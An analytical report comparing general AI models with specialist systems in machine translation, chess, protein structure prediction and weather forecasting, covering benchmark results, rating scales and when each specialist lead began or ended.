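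Counting from 2016 would give specialized systems a lead of about eight years in well-resourced languages, but for the first few of those years there was no general model worth comparing. The lead also didn't shrink steadily. On English to French, general models went from 5 to 33 BLEU in 15 months, and about three and a half years later one was competing for first place. The length of the lead therefore reflects the late arrival of general models more than the strength of specialized ones. The evidence that the lead ended suddenly is incomplete, because BLEU scores and WMT ranks can't be joined into one curve.

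### Specialists built on general models

The specialized systems that now compete with frontier models differ in kind from those that led before 2023. Nearly all the teams in 2025 used language models, most often by fine-tuning an open-weight one. The older kind of dedicated translation system did badly. Meta's NLLB, which covers 200 languages, tied for eighth in Bhojpuri but came 16th in Icelandic and 18th in Serbian.

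Some of the new specialists are very good for their size. Shy-hunyuan-MT has only 7 billion parameters, but it came second, ahead of GPT-4.1, in Russian and Czech, and tied with Gemini in Italian and Korean. Algharb, a fine-tuned version of Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters, won English to Chinese, scoring 1.5 points more than Claude 4, the best general model in that pair. This reopened the specialists' lead, as happened in finance, but in only one language pair.

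The weaknesses of these systems are just as striking. Shy-hunyuan-MT scored 1.7 in Bhojpuri and came last among the systems that people judged.

### Why automatic rankings overrate some specialists

In August 2025, before the human results were ready, the organizers published an automatic ranking. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in every language pair that humans would later judge, except the Bhojpuri one. Human raters later placed it between 8th and 12th in Japanese. In Egyptian Arabic, they gave it a score of 3.2 and gave 77.0 to GPT-4.1, which was well below it in the automatic ranking. In 2024, Unbabel-Tower70B had also come first in every automatic ranking, but human raters did not place it first in every pair.

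Both systems had been tuned to automatic measures like those used to rank them. Tower used minimum Bayes risk decoding, which generates many candidate translations, scores each against the others with an automatic measure, and submits the one with the highest average score. Unbabel's measure was COMET, a model trained to predict human ratings, which the organizers also used in their ranking. Tencent used automatic measures as rewards in GRPO, the training method that Bridgewater also started from.

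An automatic measure makes mistakes, and a system that searches for high scores will find them. Suppose 2 of 100 candidate translations contain an error that the measure scores as good style. A system that picks at random will rarely submit one of them, but a system that picks the highest-scoring candidate may do so nearly every time. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) had warned of this bias when they published the automatic results in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*.

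*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) shows how large such mistakes can be. The team generated translations with seven families of models and used three automatic measures to help choose one for each document in the 2026 contest. For one text to be translated into Kazakh, the candidate that scored best on all three measures was in fluent Russian, so the team had to add a separate language check.

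Human raters later scored the chosen translations. Those from GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro scored within about 2 points of the strongest systems in the contest, while those from open-weight models, usually translation specialists such as Google's TranslateGemma or Tencent's HY-MT1.5, were 14 to 17 points behind. The documents where the team chose an open-weight model's translation were no harder, since Gemini's own entry scored about the same on both groups of documents. But the team may have chosen some of these translations because the measures overrated them, so the open-weight models are probably better on average than the gap suggests.

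### Near parity in 2026

WMT (2026) planned to have people judge every system in the 2026 contest, with fewer ratings for the weaker ones. Kanojia and colleagues analyzed the human scores for 16 of the 23 language pairs. Human translators came first overall. The six strongest systems were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and four submissions called TRIVE, Wayfinder, Lumen and UvA-MT.

The analysis compares each of these six with the team's own entry on the same passages. The average gaps for Gemini, TRIVE, Wayfinder and Lumen are within 0.3 points of one another, close enough to call the four level. They are about 2 points ahead of GPT-5.5 and UvA-MT. The averages combine all the languages, so they don't show how many language pairs a general model won and can't be compared directly with the counts for 2024 and 2025.

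Of the four submissions, Lumen is the clearest example of a fine-tuned specialist. *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 that went through further pretraining, fine-tuning on examples, reinforcement learning and training on another model's feedback. At least two of the others rely heavily on a scaffold. Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists Wayfinder as an agentic system that combines translations and checks the result. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes a series of translations, each meant to refine the last. Language models then compare the candidates two at a time, and the one with the most wins becomes the final translation.

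Newer general models have come out since, and so has a newer specialist. In November 2026, Tencent released Hy-MT3, which covers 102 languages, up from 38 in the previous version. The largest model has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion at a time, which makes it cheap to run. Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026) compares it with frontier models that reason before answering, on a scale from 0 to 100:

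| System | Chinese and 32 other languages | Chinese and 64 less-resourced languages | WMT 2026 texts | Mandarin and five minority languages or dialects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy-MT3 (30 billion) | 94.1 | 91.5 | 85.6 | 83.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94.1 | 93.8 | 89.5 | 92.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.1 | 93.9 | 89.2 | 90.6 |
| Microsoft Translator | 85.7 | 76.4 | 66.5 | 55.8 |
| Tower-Plus (72 billion) | 79.6 | 52.2 | 65.6 | 27.6 |

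Hy-MT3 matches the frontier models in the first column and trails them in the others, which fits the 2025 pattern. The previous version scored only 63.9 in the second column, so Tencent has closed most of the gap there by adding languages.

These scores come from an automatic measure that Tencent built partly to guide its own development, so they may be biased toward Hy-MT3. Two language models grade the translations. When Tencent compared them with professional annotators, the models picked the better of two translations 60% of the time, against 55% for the average annotator. A gap of 2 points between systems is therefore weak evidence that one is better. On a second automatic measure, Hy-MT3 averaged only about 1 point below GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 across all the tests.

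Unbabel released Tower-Plus, a specialized translation model with 72 billion parameters, in 2025. On the 2026 WMT texts it scored 65.6, almost the same as Gemma 4 E4B, one of Google's smallest general models, which scored 65.4 without reasoning first.

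## Chess: a lead that stands in play but not in building the player

Dedicated translation systems lost their lead after about five years, but chess engines, programs that only play and analyze chess, have kept theirs. The strongest engine, Stockfish, is free and runs on an ordinary computer, and general models playing unaided are much weaker. But general models can now write strong engines, which makes it harder to say what would count as catching up.

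### What a gap in Elo ratings means

Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which the gap between two players predicts how many points each will score. A win is worth one point and a draw half a point. Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, use the standard formula to rate general models:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) / 400))

Two players with equal ratings can each expect half a point per game. A player rated 400 points below the opponent can expect 1/11 of a point. With a gap of 1,800 points, 10^(1,800/400) is about 31,600, so the weaker player can expect about one point in 31,600 games, from a single win or two draws. Nobody plays matches long enough to check the formula at this gap, so the result means little more than that the weaker player would practically never score.

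The formula uses only the difference between ratings. Adding 500 points to everyone on a list would change none of its predictions, so a rating means little outside the group of players it came from. CCRL, a group of volunteers who run games between engines, publishes several rating lists. In Banks (2026), *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, Stockfish 18 is rated 4093 on one list for games with shuffled starting positions and 3829 on another. The engine Dragon 3.3 is 95 points behind it on both.

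### Engines and general models on separate scales

Stockfish's ratings are lower for ordinary chess. A CCRL (2026) blitz list put Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 on eight processors in May. In June, a tester gave 3650 as the CCRL figure for Stockfish 18 in a reply to Hogarth's *Sable 1.6*, a computer chess forum post presenting a new engine. Version 19 followed by early September, and Stockfish's developers report a gain of up to 44 points over version 18.

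General models have much lower ratings on their own lists. The AI Chess Leaderboard has separate rankings for "reasoning" and "continuation", and Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, gives the leaders of both. *ChessBench* (2026), a Claude-written summary of another benchmark's results, gives a far lower figure for the best model.

| List | System | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| CCRL, as the forum tester quoted it | Stockfish 18 | 3650 |
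| AI Chess Leaderboard, reasoning (April 2026) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1869 |
| AI Chess Leaderboard, continuation (April 2026) | Gemini 3 Pro | 1810 |
| ChessBench (July 2026) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1149 |

The ratings in the table are not all on one scale, so subtracting 1869 from 3650 does not give a reliable gap of about 1,800 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro appears twice, with ratings 720 points apart. On a single scale, that difference would mean the same model should score 98% in one entry against the other.

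The lists differ in their opponents and rules. Kolasani and colleagues' benchmark bases its scale on an early version of Dragon, whose adjustable skill levels have estimated chess.com ratings. The notes to the LLM Chess leaderboard warn against comparing such ratings with those from other groups of players. The chessbenchllm list approximates ratings on a different website, Lichess, and a model forfeits the game on its second illegal move. Kaggle's Game Arena ranks models by their games against one another, with over a hundred matches per pair, according to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*.

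To connect the rating scales, someone would have to play general models against engines that already have CCRL ratings. Full-strength Stockfish would probably win every game, and a score of zero doesn't correspond to any finite rating gap. Measuring the gap would require a chain of weaker engines.

Specialized chess programs are clearly still ahead, however. The best model that Kolasani and colleagues rated was o3 at low reasoning effort. Its rating of 758 was about the same as that of the fifth of Dragon's 25 skill levels. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models, and none could beat Maia-1100, a program that plays at the level of a human amateur. Some even lost to an opponent that chose its moves at random.

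Chess engines therefore still lead general models. Their lead has lasted just over four years, counting from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, when large numbers of people began playing chess against a general model. Counting from 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match, would give nearly thirty years, but for most of that time there was no general model to compare. The ratings above stop in July 2026. Newer models may well play better, but they are very unlikely to have closed such a large gap in five months.

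### Newer models on puzzles and in games

General models have improved quickly at chess puzzles. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) tests whether models can find the best move in 100 positions that have not appeared elsewhere. A program creates them by playing six random moves for each side, then having a weakened Stockfish finish the game. Full-strength Stockfish searches the game for positions where the weakened version missed the only best move. The program discards positions where the answer is an obvious capture.

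In December 2025, no frontier model solved as many as 40% of these puzzles. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 64.0%, the highest of 55 results in The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). Epoch AI also gave 20 of the puzzles to each of five experienced human players. The best two, rated 2400 and 2035, solved 75%, and the other three solved between 40% and 50%. The puzzles given to the humans were slightly harder than average, since AI models scored about 5 points lower on them than on the full set. GPT-5.6 Sol was probably between the two groups, although each person attempted only 20 puzzles. In October, Epoch AI released a second version of the test. Its scores are broadly similar to those on the first but not exactly comparable.

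A perfect score wouldn't show that a general model plays as well as Stockfish. Stockfish supplied the answers, so a model can match it on this test but not beat it. The puzzles also use only positions with one clearly best move, and the prompt describes each position in full. In a real game, a player has to find good moves for hours, often when several look reasonable.

Full games also show that general models are improving, but not how far they still have to go. *Can LLMs Play Chess?* (Saplin, September 2025) reported that GPT-5 could beat an average chess.com player. In February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led Kaggle's chess ranking, well ahead of the previous Gemini generation (Kelly, 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*). That ranking comes from games between general models, so even if all of them improved a great deal, it would not show whether they had gained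 on chess engines.

### Why general models play badly

The most obvious problem is illegal moves. A model that sees only a record of the moves so far has to work out where every piece now stands, and if it makes a mistake, it chooses its next move for the wrong position. ChessBench measures this with a coherence score, which multiplies the share of moves that are legal by the share of games completed without an illegal move. GPT-5.4 has the best score, 0.915, so up to 8.5% of its games may contain an illegal move, while people who know the rules rarely make one.

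*ChessBench* attributes weak play to losing track of the board, but its figures don't fit that explanation well. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a coherence score of only 0.810, yet its rating is 120 points above GPT-5.4's. In another test, Claude Opus made legal moves 8% of the time without a list of legal moves and 73% of the time with one. Choosing from a list requires no knowledge of the board, so the failures in the remaining 27% of cases must have some other cause, such as formatting errors or not following instructions.

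Kolasani and colleagues let models request the current position and a list of legal moves on every turn before moving, so the models had little need to remember the board. Each model played 30 games against an opponent that moved at random. Models without special training in reasoning still lost 72% of their games because they repeatedly gave invalid moves or commands, or never made a move, compared with 24% for reasoning models. At low effort, o3 won 90% of its games and drew the rest. Yet the same version of o3 was rated only 758 against Dragon, so following the rules isn't enough to play well.

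A second cause is the lack of deep search. A typical position has around 30 legal moves, so two moves by each side can produce about 30⁴, or 810,000, sequences. An engine examines huge numbers of these, scores the positions they lead to, and skips branches that can't change its choice. Kelly says engines like Stockfish evaluate millions of positions per second, while language models rely on pattern recognition to narrow down the moves they consider.

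A reasoning model can also look ahead by writing out possible moves, but this is slow. *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (Tang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which GPT-5 wrote an average of 12,193 tokens per puzzle. At only ten tokens per position, it could consider about 1,200 positions, which Stockfish gets through in roughly a thousandth of a second.

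The third cause is that AI companies have little reason to train their models for chess. According to an article that O'Reilly republished, developers devoted most of the training to abilities that don't help in chess, and anyone who wants a chess engine can already use one. Epoch AI itself considers chess to have little wider significance. Programming was different because OpenAI tracked o3's contest results during training and companies can sell a model that writes good code.

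Chess is also hard to train for, even though Stockfish can check any answer. Earlier attempts at reinforcement learning produced no meaningful improvement, and Tang and colleagues think the starting models were too weak. With GRPO, the method Bridgewater started from, a model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong, because none of them scores above the group's average. Written examples of good reasoning could give a model a better start, but they are scarcer in chess than in mathematics because published chess analysis rarely explains each step.

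This obstacle is probably much smaller for the newest frontier models, which already solve many puzzles. A company that wanted to could probably make such a model better at chess, but getting it to beat Stockfish would be harder.

### C1: a small model tuned for puzzles

Tang and colleagues found a way around the shortage of examples. They started with a small version of Qwen3, with 4 billion parameters, that could solve almost no puzzles. They used Stockfish to find the best sequence of moves for each training puzzle, then gave the solution to Gemini 3 Flash, a general model, which wrote an explanation of 4 to 10 sentences as if it were working out the answer itself. The explanation could not mention that the answer had been supplied.

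The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 on about 40,000 of these puzzles. The model, called C1, could now solve enough puzzles for reinforcement learning to work, so they trained it on roughly 40,000 more and rewarded it only when its move matched Stockfish's. They made sure both sets included rare tactics, such as promoting a pawn to something other than a queen.

C1 solved 48.1% of the test puzzles, beating seven of the nine proprietary models in the comparison, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 (25.6%) and Gemini 3 Flash (40.8%), which had written C1's explanations. It also used about a hundredth as many tokens as the other models. But GPT-5 scored 76.7% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.4%, so C1 has never been ahead of the best general models. These scores aren't comparable with Epoch AI's, partly because Tang and colleagues gave every model a list of the pieces and the legal moves.

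In chess tests by Liu and colleagues, a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 similarly came close to much larger reasoning models. Fine-tuning can therefore make a small language model far better at chess, but neither study produced a model that rivals chess engines.

### Building a player instead of playing

A general model that plays chess badly can still write a program that plays well. The program can track the board exactly and search as deeply as the computer allows. It can also learn from games against itself, so it doesn't need written explanations.

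In April 2026, Sherwood and colleagues gave coding agents three hours to build a Connect Four player in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game-playing system. Such a player combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that uses the network to look ahead. It plays many games against itself, then trains the network on the moves the search selected and the results of the games, which improves the next round of search.

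In seven of eight trials, the player built by Claude Opus 4.7 beat a perfect Connect Four solver when moving first. In Connect Four, two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns and six rows, and the first to get four in a line wins. Mathematicians showed in 1988 that the first player can always win by starting in the middle column. A perfect solver can calculate who will win from any position if both sides play their best, but when it moves second, it will still lose unless its opponent makes a mistake.

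Winning is still difficult, because the first player needs 21 discs if the solver holds out for as long as possible, and must not throw away the advantage with any of them. Nobody can beat the solver when it moves first, so winning when moving first is the best possible result against it. Such wins don't prove that Claude's players were perfect, because the solver may have tested only a few of the possible lines of play. Connect Four is also far simpler than chess, which nobody has solved, and the AlphaZero method was already public.

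### Sable: a chess engine written in a week

Dylan Hogarth, a hobbyist, used Claude to make a chess engine called Sable in about a week. According to Hogarth, Claude wrote the code and tested it in a chat session, while he set the goals, made the design decisions and ran the training on his home computer.

Sable searches ahead in the same general way as Stockfish. It scores positions with a small neural network, called an NNUE, that runs quickly on an ordinary processor because it updates only part of its calculation after each move. The network began with no chess knowledge and trained on games that Sable played against itself. Hogarth repeated this four times, each time using the improved network to score a new set of positions.

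Hogarth estimated Sable's strength from matches against four engines with known CCRL ratings. For example, Sable scored about 54% in 180 games against Stash v30, rated 3166. That score corresponds to an Elo lead of nearly 30 points, or a rating of about 3195. The other three matches gave estimates between 3150 and 3260, and he settled on roughly 3200.

The forum tester who had quoted a CCRL figure for Stockfish also ran a tournament that included Sable. Sable's rating was 3356 on a scale that put Stockfish 18 at 3814. The tester said to subtract 150 points from every rating to compare it with CCRL, which brings Sable to 3206. That is very close to Hogarth's estimate, although with only 72 games the margin of error is about 65 points either way.

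Stockfish was rated 458 points above Sable in that tournament, so Sable could expect to score about one point in 15 games. That is a clear defeat, but a normal result between two engines. No general model in the studies above has shown anything like that strength when choosing the moves itself.

It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to Claude. The techniques in Sable were well known, and a forum member asked whether Hogarth or Claude had suggested them. If Hogarth did, Sable is mainly evidence that Claude can turn a knowledgeable person's plan into working code. Another member dismissed such engines as a mixture of stolen code, but Hogarth says none of Sable's code came from another engine. Even so, Claude could draw on decades of public work by engine developers.

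### Does building a specialist count as catching up?

For someone who only wants strong chess, there is a good case that a general model catches up with specialized systems if it can write a strong chess engine. That person gets a strong player whether the model chooses the moves or writes the program that does. General models used Lean as an outside tool when they caught up in formal mathematics, and an engine could be seen as another tool. A general model that can also make its own tools seems more capable than one that depends on tools made by others.

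The case against counting Sable's result as Claude's is that Claude takes no part in the games. The finished engine runs without any general model, as Stockfish does. Its success shows that a specialized program is still the better way to play chess, even when a general model writes it. Counting the result could also make parity meaningless, because an agent with internet access could download Stockfish and match it immediately.

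The second answer is more useful for dating leads. A parity date should show when a general model could do the work itself, with any tools disclosed, and by that measure chess engines still lead. Even if Sable counted as Claude's own result, it would be hundreds of points below Stockfish. In Connect Four, where no player can do better than the solver, the same generous count would give Claude parity when it moves first.

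Building a strong chess engine once took specialist programmers a long time, and Stockfish has been in development since 2008. Now a hobbyist using a general model can build an engine within about 450 rating points of Stockfish in a week. A narrow-AI regime would make general models unavailable for this work.

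## Proteins and weather: specialists trained on measurements, not text

General models are also far behind specialists at predicting protein structure and weather. By early December 2026, specialists had led for six years in protein structure and just over four in weather. As with Stockfish, developers built the leading systems from scratch rather than from a general model. But general models have begun to beat specialists at some other protein tasks, and one did so after training on the same data as a specialist.

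### Millions of numbers instead of words

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a particular shape. A structure predictor takes the sequence of residues and returns coordinates for the atoms. A weather model takes the current state of the atmosphere and predicts its state some hours later.

*Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) describes a small version of GraphCast, Google DeepMind's forecasting model. At each point on a one-degree global grid, the model predicts six quantities, such as temperature and humidity, at 13 levels of the atmosphere, plus five at the surface. That is 83 values at each of about 65,000 points, or 5.4 million numbers for every six-hour step. A ten-day forecast takes 40 steps, or more than 200 million numbers, which GraphCast produces with only 36.7 million parameters. A language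 model would have to write each number out as text.

The training data are different too. Structure predictors learn from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that laboratories determined by experiment. Weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of decades of past weather. Text about proteins and storms contains very little of this information.

Developers also shape the architecture to the problem. On an ordinary map grid, points crowd together near the poles. According to *Diffusion Precipitation Generation with Medium-range Weather Forecasting* (2026), GraphCast avoids this by moving its data onto a mesh based on an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's structure predictor, keeps an entry for every pair of residues and updates each entry using the pairs that link both residues to a third, because if residue A is close to B and B is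 close to C, then A can't be far from C.

### AlphaFold and its successors

Every two years, a contest called CASP asks entrants to predict protein structures that nobody has published yet. In November 2020, AlphaFold 2 was far more accurate than any earlier system, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). Its median score was 92.4 out of 100 on the contest's main measure, GDT:

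GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

P₁ is the percentage of residues within 1 ångström (a ten-millionth of a millimeter) of their true position once the predicted and true structures are lined up, P₂ is the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. A prediction with 70% of its residues within 1 ångström, 90% within 2 and all of them within 4 scores 90. The organizers considered that level comparable to experiment.

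AlphaFold 2 gets much of its information from related proteins in other species. When two residues touch, a mutation in one often comes with a compensating mutation in the other, because otherwise the protein would stop working. So residues that change together across many species are probably close together in the folded protein.

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules. Other groups have since released similar systems, including Boltz-2 in 2025 and OpenDDE in 2026.

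### General models asked for coordinates

In November 2026, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Calpha*, tested whether frontier models could do this work themselves. They asked four general models to write the coordinates of one atom per residue for 180 proteins, using a fixed prompt and no tools. They scored the answers with the TM-score:

TM-score = average over all residues of 1 / (1 + (d / d₀)²)

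Here d is the distance between a residue's predicted and true positions, and d₀ is a reference distance that grows with the length of the protein and is about 5 ångströms for 200 residues. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a score above 0.5 usually means the overall fold is right. The table gives average scores on three sets of 60 proteins.

| System | FoldBench | CASP 2024 | Structures from early 2025 |
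|---|---|---|---|
| ESMFold (specialist) | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Calpha (general model with a specialist attached) | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| ESM3, open version (specialist) | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Random path | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The general models did only slightly better than a random path through space. A better prompt might help, but the gap is enormous. ESMFold isn't the strongest specialist, either. On the full test sets, OpenDDE scored between 0.872 and 0.958 when it could use related sequences and between 0.368 and 0.438 when it couldn't, so much of its accuracy depends on them. Its sequence database had no cutoff date, so it may have used sequences that older systems didn't have.

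General models can predict some features of protein structure. In *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence*, Mungall and Joachimiak (2026) asked models to name 20 pairs of residues that are far apart in the chain but close together in the folded protein. For 12 proteins with no close relative among previously released structures, 37% of Claude Fable 5.2's pairs were right, compared with 28% for Gemini 4 Neon, 19% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 2% by chance. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, scored 8%, although differences in settings make the comparison rough. The study didn't include AlphaFold results for the same proteins. Opus 5.5 was tested in both studies, so a model can evidently identify some of the contacts in a protein and still be unable to write its coordinates.

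Calpha is an attempt to build this ability into a general model. Liu and colleagues fed features from ESM2, a specialist model for protein sequences, into the open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B. When a user asks for a structure, Qwen passes its internal state to SimpleFold, another specialist, which produces the coordinates. The result is much better than anything the frontier models wrote, but it doesn't count as parity because Calpha relies on specialists to process the sequence and produce the structure.

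Putting Qwen in the middle didn't improve the predictions either. When the team connected ESM2 directly to SimpleFold, the average score was higher on all three full test sets, and the advantage was clearest for long proteins. The two versions were trained differently, so Qwen may not fully explain the difference. The protein training also reduced Qwen's general ability somewhat, lowering its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, from 77.4% to 70.3%.

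The experiments suggest that training on structures matters more than a special architecture. SimpleFold uses a standard transformer, the same basic design as a language model, and still scores close to ESMFold. But when the team replaced a small pretrained SimpleFold with an untrained copy, the score at the same point in training was 0.270 instead of 0.672.

Specialized systems therefore still lead in protein structure prediction. They have led for six years, counting from AlphaFold 2's result in November 2020, when GPT-3 was already available. Nobody seems to have tested GPT-3 on this task, but it is very unlikely to have done better than general models released six years later.

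### Protein tasks where the lead is smaller or gone

General models do much better when the answer is a label or a ranking. Mungall and Joachimiak changed a single residue in enzymes, either one that the enzyme needs to work or one with no known function. Claude Fable 5.2 judged all 58 enzymes with a harmless-looking change to be active, but only 3 of the 58 that had lost a necessary residue. The researchers assumed that the enzymes missing a necessary residue were inactive but did not test this. The model may have recognized the original enzymes, but it had to read the sequence to notice the change.

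In August 2026, specialists were still better than general models at ranking mutations by how well the resulting protein works. Mungall and Joachimiak summarize the PG-LLM benchmark, in which the best of 13 general models beat most specialists that use only the protein's sequence, but not the leading specialist. Specialists are also still improving. *A General Harness for Protein Foundation Model Fitness Prediction* (2026) reports a record for VenusREM2 on ProteinGym, the source of most PG-LLM tasks. VenusREM2's rankings had an average correlation of 0.556 with laboratory measurements, up 0.038 from the previous best.

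Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its general-purpose Mythos-class models beat dedicated protein language models at predicting how genetic changes to a virus used to deliver gene therapies affect the assembly of its outer shell. The measurements were unpublished, so the models can't have memorized the answers, and Anthropic says it didn't explicitly train them for the task. But it also says shell assembly is the easiest trait of this virus to predict.

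*LiveProteinBench* (2025) found a similar pattern on 12 tasks about the properties and functions of proteins. Proprietary general models beat language models specialized in biology by more than 20%. The test used only proteins validated since the start of 2025, which reduces the risk of contamination.

General models may be catching up partly because they now train on the same kind of data as specialized ones. According to Mungall and Joachimiak, Tu and Chen found that Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 predict the next residue in little-studied proteins about as well as dedicated protein language models. Tu and Chen concluded that Claude was trained on large numbers of protein sequences. Mungall and Joachimiak got lower scores when they repeated part of the test, but Fable 5.2 still correctly predicted 41% of residues in real proteins and only 12% in shuffled ones. Gemini 4 Neon showed no such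 difference, although they ran it only at low effort.

### Intern-S1-Pro against a weak specialist

*Intern-S1-Pro* (March 2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives a stronger sign that general models can absorb specialist data. The paper describes a trillion-parameter model with extra training in science. The model counts as general here because it also handles unrelated tasks such as coding and operating a computer. The laboratory compared it with a specialist language model for biology trained on the same underlying data.

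| Task | Specialist | Intern-S1-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Protein fluorescence | 2.57 | 78.14 |
| Enzyme function | 19.79 | 72.70 |
| Protein stability | 60.25 | 60.82 |
| Interaction between RNA and proteins | 74.26 | 58.51 |
| Families of non-coding RNA | 63.09 | 34.50 |
| Average of all 21 tasks | 39.24 | 52.45 |

Intern-S1-Pro won 17 of the 21 tasks. The team argues that a larger, more general model makes better use of the same data. But Intern-S1-Pro also trained on a more fluently worded version of the data, so size and generality may not explain the whole difference.

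The specialist was also a weak point of comparison. *Biology-Instructions* (2024) introduced it as a baseline for a new dataset. It is a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about DNA, RNA and proteins, rather than a system designed around proteins. Its fluorescence score was near zero, which suggests that it had learned almost nothing about that task, so we can't infer much about how good Intern-S1-Pro is from its 75-point lead. The team didn't compare Intern-S1-Pro with ESM models, AlphaFold or any other dedicated protein system, so the result doesn't establish a parity date for proteins.

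General ability was evidently not enough without the biological data. On the same benchmark, Intern-S1-Pro scored 52.5, Gemini 3 Pro 12.0 and GPT-5.2 10.2. Intern-S1-Pro's biology training also doesn't seem to have weakened it much elsewhere. It scored 86.6 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 83.5 for its predecessor, whereas Calpha's much smaller base model lost 7 points. A larger model may have more room for both biological and general knowledge, although the two projects differ in many other ways.

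The team also found that writing out a long signal, such as a recording of brain activity, as text tends to lose information, so they gave Intern-S1-Pro a separate component that reads such signals directly. With this component, the model beat four general models on all nine signal tasks in the comparison. A general model may need similar specialized components before it can compete on weather or protein structure.

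### GraphCast, GenCast and the physical models

Before 2022, the best weather forecasts came from physical models, which calculate how air, heat and moisture will move. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the leading one in two forms. HRES makes a single detailed forecast up to ten days ahead. ENS makes many forecasts from slightly different starting conditions to show how uncertain the outlook is.

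Pangu-Weather, which Huawei introduced in November 2022, was the first AI model to forecast more accurately than physics-based models. GraphCast followed a month later. It takes two states of the atmosphere six hours apart, predicts the state six hours later, then uses that prediction as input for the next step. *MAUSAM* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind trained the full version of GraphCast on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2018, and that its grid is four times as fine as the small version's. Google DeepMind reported that GraphCast beat HRES on 90% of 1,380 combinations of quantity, altitude and forecast length.

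GraphCast makes one forecast at a time, so its counterpart is HRES rather than ENS. GenCast, from December 2023, starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a plausible next state of the atmosphere. Different noise gives a different forecast, so repeating the process shows the range of possible weather. Google DeepMind reported that GenCast beat ENS on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations.

*Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (2025) points out that some GraphCast and Pangu-Weather forecasts start from ERA5 data, which forecasters can't get in real time. Versions that start from the same live data as HRES allow a fairer comparison. Physical models may still be better in the most dangerous weather. A paper cited in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) found that they beat AI models on record-breaking extremes, perhaps because a record by definition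 has no equal in the training data. AI models also still depend on physical ones, because ERA5 combines observations with ECMWF's physical model.

Specialized weather models have kept improving since GenCast. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) introduced GenCast's successor, FGN, which Google uses in its WeatherNext 2 forecasts. ECMWF put its own AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, into regular operation in 2025.

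No general model is close to these systems. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) concludes that no agent built on a language model matches GraphCast, GenCast, Pangu-Weather or Microsoft's Aurora at numerical forecasting. Nobody seems to have run a weather version of the Calpha test, probably because a global forecast contains far too many numbers for a language model to write out. In *Zephyrus* (2025), GPT-5.2 and four other language models could use weather tools for simple data analysis, but all five failed completely at global forecasts three months ahead.

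The lead in weather has therefore lasted just over four years. As in chess, the count starts with ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, when Pangu-Weather also appeared.

### Broad within one science

Some of these specialists cover much of their field. Aurora can be adapted to predict air pollution, ocean waves and tropical cyclone paths as well as ordinary weather. ESM3 works with the sequence, structure and function of proteins. Biohub's *ESM Cambrian* learned from protein sequences across life on Earth. Developers call such systems foundation models, a term they also use for GPT and Claude.

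Like AlphaFold 3, Aurora and ESM3 still count as specialists because each stays within one science. Liu and colleagues note that biomolecular models turn a fixed kind of input into a fixed kind of output, and that none can follow instructions in ordinary language. The success of Aurora or ESM3 is therefore not evidence that general models are catching up.

Covering more tasks within a science can also make a model less accurate. The open version of ESM3 covers more tasks than ESMFold but predicted structures less accurately on all three test sets. It is a small version of ESM3, though, so its size may explain some of the difference.

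### General models that call specialists

General models mostly work with these specialists rather than replace them. In *AFDBench* (2026), language models use numbers from WeatherNext 2 to write the kind of discussion that US forecasters publish with their forecasts. Language models tend to invent numbers, but reinforcement learning raised a small model's score for staying faithful to the data from 0.881 to 0.940 and nearly doubled its score for professional style. The training did not improve the forecast's accuracy, because the forecast came from WeatherNext 2.

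A general model that calls AlphaFold or GraphCast hasn't caught up with that system, just as a general model that downloaded Stockfish wouldn't have caught up in chess. Using Lean is different because Lean only checked proofs that general models had found, while a structure predictor such as AlphaFold supplies the whole answer.

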